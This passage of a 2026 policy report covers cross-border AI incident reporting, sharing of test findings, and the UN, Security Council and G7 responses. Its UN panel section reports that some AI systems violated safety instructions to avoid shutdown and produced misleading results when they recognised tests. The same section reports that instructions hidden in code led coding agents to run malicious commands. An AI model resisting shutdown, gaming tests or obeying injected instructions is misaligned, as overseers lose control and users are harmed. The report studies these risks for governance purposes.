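Many people doubt that companies will report honestly. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (The Future Society, 2026) summarises a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025. They noted that disclosure can damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Voluntary schemes therefore miss serious harms, while compulsory ones can lead companies to file poor reports just to comply. Ideas with notable support included mandatory reports for severe incidents, voluntary channels for near misses, and trusted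 intermediaries that remove identifying details before sharing information.

Frontier companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but it is unclear how much they use it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested encouraging participation by having companies pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages if they took part in good faith.

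Safe harbours raise the opposite concern, that they let careless companies escape punishment. As evidence that accountability works, Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. A sensible safe harbour would therefore resemble the aviation scheme, which protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who commit crimes or cause accidents. The safe harbour could also exclude companies that ignored earlier warnings.

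Matias and Zhang (2026) object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that rules for frontier developers miss open models and the agents that other people build with them. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer's monitoring would detect such a worm outside the lab. Wong's pilot partly addresses this objection by accepting reports from users.

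Other critics think that countries are too different for a common system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* gives them some support. It found 27 provisions on serious incident reporting and 78 cases where it confirmed that there was none. Some of The Future Society's experts also stressed that countries have different risk tolerances and capacities. Its report recommends connecting national systems without making them identical. That would be enough for warnings, since Portugal can act on an American alert whatever its own reporting rules are. Learning from incidents also requires countries' reports to record the same basic facts.

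Finally, some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues argue that a system built around single events either raises a permanent alarm about such harm or misses it entirely. They suggest following the example of banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could regularly report how common these harms are and send a warning when a rate rises abnormally, although they would first have to measure the same thing in the same way.

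## What can governments tell each other about AI tests and security flaws?

Governments can also warn one another before an AI system harms anyone. If Japan's AI institute discovers that a widely used model will help people attack water plants, it can tell Kenya before anyone tries. Such warnings are most useful to countries that cannot test models themselves. But the details in a warning could also show an attacker what to do, so governments have to decide which details to share and with whom.

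### What is worth sharing, and with whom?

Test methods are the least sensitive kind of information. A method explains how testers set up a model, what sort of task they gave it and how they scored the answers. Publishing it lets other countries repeat the test. The exact questions may need to stay secret even when they are harmless, because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model's score would then be a poor measure of its ability.

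Test results are only useful with some context. "The model failed to break into the network" could mean that the model is weak, that its safeguards stopped it, or that the testers gave up early. A government receiving the result needs to know which version of the model the testers used, whether the safeguards were on, and how many attempts and which tools the model had.

Findings about dangerous capabilities need more care. It may be safe to tell the public that a model can help with a step in making a nerve agent, but the test transcript could contain the instructions. A working jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) is also risky to publish. The developer should hear about it first, because only the developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers.

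Software flaws that AI finds are different because they are usually in someone else's product, such as a hospital's database, and the product's maker has to repair them.

Cybersecurity teams already label sensitive information with a scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol. "Red" information is only for the people in the exchange. "Amber" information may go to others in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients, if they need it to protect themselves. "Green" information may go to the wider security community, and "clear" information to anyone. AI institutes could use the same labels, for example like this:

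| Information | Label | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods, without secret questions | Clear | Everyone |
| Summary of results | Green before the model's release, then clear | All AI institutes and response teams, then everyone |
| Working jailbreak | Amber | The developer, then institutes and other developers whose models share the weakness |
| Software flaw with no fix yet | Amber | The software's maker, then national response teams |
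| Details of help with weapons | Red | The developer and a few governments with security-cleared specialists |
| A fix or protective advice | Clear | Everyone |

Governments can share some information more widely over time. A software flaw becomes less dangerous as people install the fix, but instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous. The labels have no legal force. A government that classifies a finding can normally share it only with countries that have agreed to protect its secrets.

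### The network of AI institutes

The main group for sharing test methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

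The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety", which the American and British institutes had already removed from their own names. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The American institute, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said in February that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

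The network now focuses on how to measure AI systems and leaves governments to decide which results indicate too much danger. It completed its first best-practice document around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document covers how outside evaluators can choose a test, make results comparable, keep logs and find errors. It also covers capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. Without this step, a government could wrongly reassure others about a model that a determined criminal would use more skilfully.

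Members have also published separate papers. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole system, including the tools and data around a model. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test will inform. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding details such as jailbreaks and test data on hacking or weapons, an approach called "selective disclosure".

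### Why did teams get different results from the same model?

The network has run three joint testing exercises. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were missing from a text. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the scores, and so could the techniques engineers use to run large models more cheaply.

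Singapore led the second exercise, which reported its results in June 2025. Teams tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

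Scoring caused some of the differences. The teams had another AI model judge the answers and then had people check them, and the model and the people sometimes disagreed. If a chatbot refused a request in its first sentence but gave useful advice on fraud in its third, one judge could count that as a refusal and another as a failure. Translation mattered too, because a literal translation of an English scam may sound so odd in Telugu that it no longer tests the same thing. The participants recommended translations suited to the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

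The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The teams used open and closed models but were mainly interested in the testing methods. Settings such as the number of attempts affected the scores, and testers had to read the agents' records to tell a real failure from a fault in the test.

Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts an agent gets. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. A team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10%, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65%, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing them might think the second team had tested a much more dangerous model.

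The exercises are good evidence that governments need to share their test settings along with their scores. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous current frontier models are, because all three took place in 2024 and 2025. They also took months to prepare and report, so a government deciding this week whether to warn its hospitals about a new model could use the shared methods but would need a faster way to get another country's results.

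### What can't the network do?

The network cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a weakness. Some members, such as the EU, have powers over developers under their own laws, but other members cannot use those powers.

Network members have uneven access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society. Britain's AISI has also tested several companies' models before release. Other members may have to rely on open models, the versions companies sell to the public or what CAISI and AISI choose to tell them. If CAISI finds a problem in an unreleased American model, for example, Kenya's institute may be unable to check the finding.

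China is still not a member, although Asia Society mentions a Chinese technical network, CnAISDA, that could take part in talks. Institutes elsewhere can download and test Chinese open models after release, but they cannot count on China to warn them about a dangerous model still in the laboratory. The United States and China would have to exchange testing practices through their own channel.

Countries outside the network also need practice as well as documents. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere but can invest in testing and simulations, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice-president, suggested that poorer countries join large technology companies in red-team exercises,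 in which testers act as attackers. A government that has practised this way is more likely to understand a warning.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 governments faced a finding too sensitive to share through a network of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank logins and private messages secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

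The findings became public on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies say the newly found weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the call for a faster switch.

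Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had heard about it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

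This looks like a good example of fast sharing, but outsiders cannot tell how fast it was. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exact discovery dates, and neither Washington nor London has said when the briefing took place. The companies could have taken anywhere from hours to weeks to tell the government, and Britain could have known for anywhere from days to months.

The US government may also have tried to limit the research itself. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reports by the New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before the public warning. According to the New York Times, a small team working closely with the NSA would do any further work. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied this.

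The public messages were confusing. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the newer cryptography. The attack was unrelated to the warning, but many people could not tell. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to judge the threat, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). A US official eventually told people that they did not have to hoard food.

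Secrecy about the algorithms also encouraged people to guess. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used by websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, concluded from the list that the problem probably lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, a common method for exchanging keys and signing messages. Adam Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, replied that the list just followed NSA rules from 2016 (Cornelißen, 2026, *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto*). Whoever is right, attackers can read public instructions too, so a government should assume that a list of things to replace gives them clues.

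### What did other countries receive?

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI named only the United States government. Martin's report also names Britain. Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the same intelligence alliance, so they may have received a private briefing too, but neither source mentions one.

Germany's position is harder to interpret. On 3 December its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommended a fast switch to post-quantum methods. It said it could not rule out AI producing results, public or non-public, that would endanger current cryptography, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*. The BSI may have worded this carefully because it knew nothing more, or because it had promised to keep a secret.

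| Recipient | What is publicly known by 5 December |
|---|---|
| US government | The companies told it first and consulted it about disclosure |
| Britain | Its US partner briefed it through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, a US internet company | Its chief executive said it had received a briefing but could not give details |
| Germany | It urged a faster switch without saying whether it had received a briefing |
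| Most other countries | Public warnings and technical advice |

A private company may therefore have known more about the threat than some governments did. There was a practical reason to brief Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic and can protect millions of sites by changing its own systems. But an Indonesian minister could reasonably ask why a Californian company had received a briefing when Indonesia's cybersecurity agency may not have.

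The countries outside the circle did receive the most useful advice, which was to switch to the new standards. They can follow it without knowing how the attack works. But they lack the information to set priorities. A ministry with enough money to replace half its systems this year needs to know whether to begin with its tax records, its diplomatic messages or the signatures on its software updates.

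Foreign governments also have to trust the NSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that many cryptographers view the agency as a malicious actor, yet it released the most useful technical information that week. NIST, which sets US civilian cryptography standards, published one short statement without technical details. A country that the NSA spies on might suspect the agency of using the flaw while keeping it secret. There is no public evidence that it did, but the suspicion would give foreign governments a reason to want to hear from the companies directly or from a civilian agency.

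### Can existing cyber channels carry these warnings?

More than a hundred countries have a national computer security response team, which receives reports of attacks and helps victims. Many of these teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association founded in 1990, and already know whom to call abroad. The UN has kept a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents since 2024. Allied agencies also publish joint warnings, as the NCSC's *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors* shows. Governments could use these channels for AI without creating a new international body.

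Response teams also have long experience with coordinated disclosure, a procedure for repairing software flaws before attackers learn about them:

1. The person who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker.
2. They agree how long to wait before publishing. Google's security researchers, for example, normally allow 90 days.
3. The maker writes a repair. If several companies' products share the flaw, a response team can contact them all at once.
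4. The maker releases the repair, and the finder publishes the details, often after giving users some time to install it.

This procedure suits ordinary software flaws that an AI model has found. The main difficulty is the number of reports. A model might find hundreds of flaws in a week, while the volunteer who maintains a free program can repair only three. Governments could help by paying for maintenance and by asking AI companies to check each report and suggest a repair before sending it.

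Jailbreaks fit the procedure less well. A developer can block one wording and find that a slightly different one still works, so there may be no clear date when publication becomes safe. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. The cryptographic weaknesses fit even less well, because no single company owns the mathematics and replacing it takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems remains the end of 2030.

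National laws can also restrict sharing. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules also forbid people to share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft but not to Japan's response team. American officials worry that China's security services use the reports for hacking, and other countries have similar worries about the NSA.

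AI institutes and response teams would need to work together. A response team can reach power companies and hospitals within hours but may not know whether a claim about a model is credible. An institute can explain what the model did, but it may have no staff on call at night, so a simple arrangement would be for the institute to assess the finding and the response team to send the warning.

### Does sharing dangerous findings spread them?

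Each government that learns about a security flaw might leak it, and some would want it for their own hackers. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, so nobody should send a working attack to every government. As an invented example, if each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with ten recipients and about 98% with all 193 UN members.

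Keeping a flaw secret can also be dangerous. In 2017 hackers published an attack on Windows that the NSA had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it. Many organisations had not installed the fix, and in May malicious software called WannaCry used the flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Earlier disclosure would have given those hospitals more time to install the fix, though some would probably still not have done so.

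How long a security flaw stays secret depends on how easily others can find it. Two companies found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could too. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A rival may need months or years to catch up, but defenders can use that time only if someone warns them about the weaknesses.

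Governments can reduce the risk by sharing the remedy more widely than the details of the flaw. In a case like the one in December, a few specialists would receive the mathematics. At the same time, every national response team would receive a short notice saying what kind of system to protect first, how urgent the work is and which replacement to use. The notice might still help an attacker guess the flaw, so governments would have to judge how much detail to include. They would usually have to share much less about a biological weapons finding, where there may be no remedy to install.

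## What can the United Nations do?

The UN gives every government a place to discuss risks that a few allies might otherwise handle among themselves. Since 2025 it has had two bodies devoted to AI, one for science and one for discussion. Neither can make rules, but the Security Council can, and it debated AI in September and November 2026.

### What did the General Assembly create?

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology policy, UN members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

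The scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regional groups. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They publish a report each year, and shorter briefs when they see a need. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting.

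The Assembly withheld almost every power a regulator needs. The panel can assess evidence but may not prescribe policy. Neither body can demand a company's records, inspect a laboratory or order anyone to report an incident. The resolution also limits both to "the non-military domain". If an army's AI agent damaged a hospital network abroad, the panel would probably have no mandate to study the case.

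The United States opposed even this modest arrangement, but in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members. A majority of the Assembly can therefore create an institution over US objections.

### What did the scientific panel find?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months of work. Its members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They reviewed existing research and did not test models themselves. The report reflects broad agreement, but members did not have to endorse every point.

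The most worrying findings are about whether people can control AI agents. Nobody can scientifically guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and evidence is growing that some already break them. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and can produce misleading results.

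Outsiders can make agents act against the people who use them. The panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read. The agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. These attacks cross borders easily, because a programmer in Brazil may use an American agent to read code that a stranger in a third country posted.

On safeguards, the panel found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, although some laws require disclosures. Developers of closed models have more control over misuse than developers of open ones, but the panel judged even that control insufficient.

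The panel also doubted that adding a human reviewer makes an agent safe, since having a person approve every step, or only the final result, does not automatically improve the outcome. It suggested assigning people to tasks with high uncertainty or difficult ethical judgements. Regulators still lack a measurable standard for when a person must step in and whether that person can undo what the agent has done.

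In its report, the panel could not say with confidence whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies or how it will affect overall employment. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic remains poorly understood. The panel also lacked evidence on which governance measures work. This is especially a problem for the UN, because governments have asked it to help them choose among those measures.

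AI also changes too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The panel expected that agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, and by December they were often finishing tasks that take a day or more. The Hugging Face break-in began ten days after the report came out. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the panel described the break-in in a brief in September. Two months is quick for a UN publication, but governments needed to know within days whether their own systems were at risk.

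The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Before then, the panel plans briefs on subjects including child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. The brief on governance measures could be the more useful of the two for cross-border risks, if governments and companies supply the necessary data.

### Do governments need two scientific assessments?

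The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers some of the same topics. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs it, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| | UN panel's preliminary report | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | Request from governments after the Bletchley summit |
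| Authors | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| Role of governments | Appointed the members; do not approve the text | 29 nations nominated advisers, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU |
| Scope | Benefits and risks in seven areas, including jobs, health, human rights and culture | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |

The two reports agree that safeguards lag behind what AI can do. At the launch of the safety report, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). However, the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the panel cites the safety report for several of its main points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A mistake in the safety report could therefore reappear in the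 panel's report.

Two reports are still useful because they serve different readers. More than 160 UN members nominated no adviser to the safety report, and some of their ministers may trust a panel that their governments helped to appoint. The panel also covers problems that a report on frontier safety might treat briefly. For example, it describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The two groups would waste effort if they both spent 2027 summarising the same studies of frontier models. The panel could avoid this by relying on the safety report for technical detail and concentrating on countries and languages that researchers have neglected.

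Tanner and colleagues list an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors arguing that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. The panel says its members had full discretion over the content and that the drafting staff answered to them on matters of substance. But the secretariat sits inside the UN and depends on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Those donors have not necessarily influenced anything, though a broader group of funders and a published list of each member's financial interests would make that easier for outsiders to check.

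### What happened at the Geneva Dialogue?

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers, and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports lower figures from the co-chairs of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Neither source explains the difference. Every UN member could attend, but about 30 seem to have stayed away even on the higher count.

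Two days is short for a meeting of that size. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for only three minutes, their speeches would have taken more than eight hours, not counting any by companies or campaigners.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

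1. AI could do much for development, but governments must weigh its benefits against its risks and build countries' capacity as well as their access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
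4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four official themes, and most groups other than governments had ranked safety first in the consultations. Yet none of the themes sets out how to test a frontier model or when to report an incident. Nor do they specify whom a developer should call if another agent breaks into a health ministry's computers. Nearly every government could accept the themes because they require so little of any of them. Military AI was missing because the resolution had excluded it.

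Some governments wanted more practical work. Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 session, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would develop shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reports that work across borders, and tests in several languages. Later they could accept one another's tests and audits. For cross-border risks, this is the most useful proposal from the Dialogue, because it would let countries keep their own laws. It would also give the second session something specific to discuss.

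Several people at the July policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe were fairly optimistic, and more than one called Geneva the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Global Network Initiative reports that groups that met immediately afterwards wanted to know who had shaped the agenda and how, and asked for more than symbolic inclusion. They complained that the UN had created places to talk but hadn't shown Global Network Initiative participants how their contributions changed the outcome. The UN could easily address this by publishing each proposal with a note on what the co-chairs did with it.

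The second session, in May 2027, will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation expects the session's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority subjects, and notes that child protection stood out in the first summary. Governments may find it easier to agree on protecting children than on frontier testing. An agreement on child protection would help many people, but it would not give governments a way to warn one another about an escaped AI agent.

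### What did the Security Council hear in September?

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The French briefing on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. All four guest speakers asked for better ways to report or disclose incidents, but their other requests differed.

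| Speaker | Other requests | What the UN could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Assess the evidence on safer designs, but not issue licences |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; secure channels for sharing weaknesses and threats | Discuss standards and use its directory of cyber contacts |
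| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; verification of commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control | Require national bans, if the Council agrees |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | More transparency and wider use of open-source tools | Help countries learn to use and test open models |

Bengio criticised the companies most. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that the race between laboratories "is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The events at Hugging Face support him on that point, but they don't settle whether the companies' preferred remedies would also protect them from smaller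 competitors.

Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, Xinhua reported. The test sounds demanding, but he did not say who should judge the evidence, so a company could decide for itself that it had passed.

Bengio's and Delangue's ideas would lead to different policies. A licence works best when a regulator can stop a company from offering a model, which is difficult once the model is on thousands of private computers. Delangue was more worried about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. The open tools he favoured would help defenders in countries without a frontier developer, but attackers could use them too. A government could reconcile the two ideas by requiring tests before developers publish the weights of their most capable models and exempting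 weaker ones.

Amodei's proposed ban looks like the easiest proposal to agree on. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a ban on AI bioweapons. Existing law covers much of this. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits its members from developing such weapons by any method, though it has no inspectors. Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to make them. A new ban would add little unless it also required AI developers to take precautions, such as testing whether a model helps with dangerous steps in making these weapons and blocking that help before release.

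### What could the Security Council do, and who could stop it?

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can decide that a situation threatens international peace and then use its Chapter VII powers to impose duties on every member state. It did this in 2001, when resolution 1373 required all states to act against the financing of terrorism, and again with resolution 1540. A similar resolution on AI could require each state to name a contact point and warn other states when an AI system under its jurisdiction has broken into foreign computers.

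A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. France asked countries to write rules within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua. Britain wanted companies to be more open and governments to prepare better for accidents. Russia said each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. The United States opposes global governance of AI, while China wants the UN to have a central role. At least two permanent members have given reason to expect a veto of any intrusive measure.

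The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as holding a meeting or inviting a speaker, so nine members can keep AI on the agenda even if a permanent member would rather drop it. Presidential statements, which are softer than resolutions, can still be hard to agree on because all 15 members have to accept the text. In September the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks, partly over wording about new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

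Attribution is also an obstacle for the Security Council. It usually deals with identifiable states or armed groups, while an AI incident may involve a private company, a model that few people can inspect, and servers in several countries. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI and has not settled when an AI risk would count as a threat to peace under Article 39. A new Council body for AI would need agreement that the permanent members do not have, so the paper recommends adapting current tools. The Council could hold regular briefings, consider AI when it discusses particular conflicts, and ask its existing experts to monitor violations that involve technology.

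These steps are realistic, and the first needs almost no new money. If the scientific panel briefed members every six months, they would have a shared account of the facts before the next crisis, when there would be less time to argue about them.

The paper also argues that repeated debates can help form customary international law, which develops when states act consistently and believe the law requires them to. This is plausible for a principle such as human control over weapons, which many governments already endorse. It is much less promising for incident reporting, because few states report incidents internationally and the United States opposes global rules.

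### What did Guterres ask for in November?

On 23 November, a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, issued a Call to Action. Such a call can show who supports an idea, but it does not oblige any government to carry it out. On the same day, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year.

He gave the Security Council more detail the next day, at an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards. He also wanted companies to be accountable for what they build, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

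Much of the debate was about war. Guterres warned against connecting AI to nuclear command systems, asked governments to begin negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and said AI-generated falsehoods make peace harder to reach. The Council can discuss these subjects, unlike the scientific panel and the Dialogue. If an AI agent caused a civilian accident that looked like a military attack, the panel could study the agent's behaviour, but the Council would handle the diplomatic crisis.

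A year is very little time to set up the independent oversight of companies that Guterres requested. UN members promised two AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and took eleven months, until August 2025, to pass the resolution creating them, even though neither has regulatory powers. Oversight of companies is far more controversial. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for it after that.

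A smaller framework is possible by November 2027. The General Assembly could adopt a resolution with shared definitions, a voluntary reporting form and a list of national contacts, and a majority could pass it without American support. The May session of the Dialogue would be a good place to test the wording, and the panel's next report could supply evidence. Companies would then know whom to call, but they could still delay a warning, and the resolution would not include the independent oversight that Guterres wants.

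### When does it help to include everyone?

The UN's large membership is an advantage for tasks that become more valuable with each country that joins. A contact list with 190 governments is better than one with 20, because nobody knows in advance where an AI agent will turn up. Training and shared evidence also become more valuable as more countries take part. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A small country is also more likely to accept advice from a body in which it has a vote than from a group it was not invited to join.

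The UN's size is a disadvantage when a task requires secrecy, quick decisions or detailed technical agreement. No government would give all UN members the details of an unpatched security flaw, and 193 delegations could not sensibly write a test of an AI system's hacking ability. A smaller group can write the test and then offer it to the UN, although countries that had no part in writing it may object.

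Adopting a text by consensus makes it harder for governments to disown later, but it also lets one determined government remove the most important clause. The Assembly can avoid this by voting, as it did when it appointed the panel, though the losing side may then ignore the result. A contact list would still be useful without the United States, but a scheme to inspect frontier laboratories would not.

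In practice, lack of money limits most of the UN's useful work more than the veto does. The panel and the Dialogue depend on donations, so a donor's budget cut could leave them without staff halfway through a report.

The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. The Assembly could ask it to compare incident reports that governments and companies submit voluntarily, with names removed, and to publish the common causes in a quarterly brief. The panel could not force anyone to contribute, but regulators in California and Brussels already receive some reports. If their laws allowed them to share anonymised summaries, the panel could look for failures that neither regulator would recognise alone. It would need a few permanent analysts and secure storage, which member states would have to finance.

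## What can the OECD, the G7, the G20 and coalitions of countries do?

The UN would need money and permission from many governments to compare incident reports. A smaller group can start sooner because fewer governments have to agree. The G7 began work on advanced AI in May 2023 and had a code of conduct for companies by October. That took about half as long as the UN needed to create its scientific panel and Dialogue. But the G7 doesn't include China or any developing country, so its agreements can leave out most of the people at risk.

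Speed also depends on the task. Leaders can approve a declaration in an afternoon, but almost two years passed between the G7's first meeting on the subject and the first published company reports.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process when Japan held its presidency. The 2023 code has 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before and after release and reporting their limitations. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it to companies in February 2025. It covers seven topics:

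1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages those risks and secures its systems
3. what it tells the public about its models
4. who is responsible for AI inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents
5. how it labels AI-generated content
6. what safety research it supports
7. how it uses AI for wider problems, such as health and climate change

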